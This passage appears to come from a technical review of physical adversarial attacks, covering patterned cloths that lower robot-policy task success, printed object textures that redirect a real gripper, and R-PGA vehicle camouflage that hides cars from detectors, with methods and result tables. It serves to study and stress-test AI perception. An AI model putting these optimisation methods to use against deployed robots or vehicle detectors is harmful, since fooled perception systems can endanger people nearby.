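where $d$ is the change that the pattern causes and $b$ is the fixed offset between the renderers. Take a single feature with $b = 2$. A pattern that shifts it by $+1$ scores 9, while one that shifts it by $-3$ scores only 1, although it disturbs the network three times as much. If the plain cloth goes through the same differentiable renderer as the patterned one, $b$ cancels and the scores become 1 and 9.

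This correction strengthened the attack on $\pi_{0.5}$, the harder target. The model completed 92.8% of its tasks with the plain cloth, but the pattern lowered this to 61.5% with the simulator's reference and 49.0% with the matched one. The difference was about two points on $\pi_0$, which failed most tasks with either version. Random patterns of similar strength lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s completion rate only to 86.4%, so most of the drop came from the optimised design.

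The attack also averages over random rotations, reflections and shifts of the pattern on the cloth's surface, which is another use of expectation over transformation. This averaging had a larger effect than the correction, lowering $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by a further 31.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the matched reference.

Cancelling the fixed offset doesn't eliminate the mismatch between the two renderers, because the pattern itself also changes the features differently in each. For the finished cloth, the two changes had similar directions (a cosine of 0.864), but the difference between them was still about half the size of the change in the simulator. Liu and colleagues leave printed cloths to future work.

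Another way to reduce the mismatch is to tune the differentiable renderer before the attack. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, adjusted PyTorch3D's lighting and material settings until the original object matched its appearance in the simulator, then kept those settings fixed while they optimised one texture for ten tasks. They warn that the attack might otherwise exploit rendering artifacts. Average task success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%, but PyTorch3D also rendered the object in the test images, so this result does not measure how much of the effect would be lost in a different renderer.

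### From a simulated gripper to a real one

*Beyond the Patch* reports results for the same kinds of adversarial object in simulation and on a real robot. The attack adjusts the object's texture using gradients computed through a differentiable renderer, while the simulator's ordinary renderer draws all the test images. The table shows how often the gripper went to the adversarial object instead of its goal.

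| Setting and object | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% |

The average falls from 74% to 59%. Each real-world figure comes from only 30 trials and could easily be off by 15 points, but all four fell. The researchers attribute the drop to lighting, shadows and print quality. They had varied the lighting at random during optimisation, and the rate stayed between 47% and 57% under steady dim or bright lamps. Under changing light from a monitor, it fell to 37% in setting A and 33% in setting B.

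The order in which the attack samples viewing distances also affects its success rate. In simulation, sampling far views before near ones redirected the gripper 80.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% for uniform sampling and 67.0% for starting with near views. Only the broad pattern is visible from far away, and fine detail learned early tends to blur when the search moves to distant views.

In this attack, the camera is mounted on the robot's wrist, so the texture affects the next viewpoint by steering the arm. The program collects viewpoints from short simulated runs, then treats them as fixed when it computes the gradient. A complete gradient would also account for how the texture changes the camera's path, which would require the renderer's derivative with respect to pose.

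### R-PGA: relightable splats and difficult views

For vehicle camouflage, *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual mesh with Gaussian splats fitted to pictures of the car. Paint can't reproduce colours that change with viewing direction, so the splats store a surface colour that is the same from every side, along with roughness, metallic sheen and the direction the surface faces. The light is separate, so the program can change it during the search, and a second network redraws the background to match. The gradient of the detector's confidence passes through the splat renderer and reaches only the surface colours.

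The camera's angles and distance vary, but not uniformly at random. Lou and colleagues noticed that different camouflages tend to fail from the same viewpoints, and that a plain average lets these failures persist. They divide the range of camera and light settings into bins and keep a running score $s_i$ of the detector's confidence in each. The program then picks bin $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

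so it practises more on the views where the detector still sees the car. If the scores equalled the current losses $\mathcal{L}_i$ exactly, this would be the same as minimising $\tau\log\sum_i \exp(\mathcal{L}_i/\tau)$. That quantity lies between the largest loss and the largest loss plus $\tau\log q$, for $q$ bins.

The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours the worst view, and the paper sets it to 1. If each score is a confidence between 0 and 1, a side view scoring 0.7 is then only about twice as likely to come up as a front view scoring 0. With $\tau = 0.1$, it would be about 1,100 times as likely. The method is therefore probably closer to a weighted average than to a true worst-case search. It looks for difficult poses by recording scores and never uses a pose gradient.

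The CARLA test used 4,320 images for each camouflage, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and views from level to directly overhead. Averaged over six detectors, average precision was 0.613 for the unpainted car, 0.476 with FCA, 0.133 with the best earlier camouflage and 0.068 with R-PGA. R-PGA's figure was 0.097 without the emphasis on difficult views and 0.126 without the relightable surface. FCA's weak result fits the pattern in *ALLUDE*, though in both cases a rival team did the testing. R-PGA's camouflage was moved from splats to CARLA's own renderer for the test, but Lou and colleagues don't report its score before the move, so any loss is unknown.

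An attack optimised with a faithful renderer can still transfer poorly between detectors. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work for the view that a renderer's fidelity largely limits how effective a physical attack can be. Their renderer models reflected light in detail, and CARLA supplies each car's pose and lighting, but the camouflages they optimised against a single detector did poorly on detectors of a very different design.

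### The toy car

Lou and colleagues also printed their camouflage and five earlier ones (DTA, ACTIVE, GRAC, GCAC and RAUCA-E2E) as stickers for a 1:24 model car, and took about 1,200 photographs of each. The table compares average precision for YOLOv3, the detector used to design the R-PGA pattern. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Camouflage | CARLA | Toy car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.913 |
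| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 |

R-PGA removed 96% of the detector's score in CARLA and 69% on the toy car. It ranked first in both tests, but the order of the others changed. ACTIVE rose from fifth of six in CARLA to second on the toy car, while GRAC lost most of its effect. A ranking from one simulator is evidently a poor guide to which camouflage will work best when printed. R-PGA's lead was also smaller on the toy car. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 over RAUCA-E2E, but the lead over ACTIVE, the runner-up, was 0.044.

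Lighting explains part of the change. Under GCAC, the detector scored 0.235 in normal light but recovered to 0.815 in low light. Under R-PGA, its score rose less, from 0.185 to 0.364, so varying the light during the search reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The photographs covered an easier range of views than the simulator images. The camera was 20 to 50 cm from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car, and pointed down at 30 or 60 degrees. The CARLA images showed the car from up to 20 metres away and included level views, which are closer to the view from another driver's camera.
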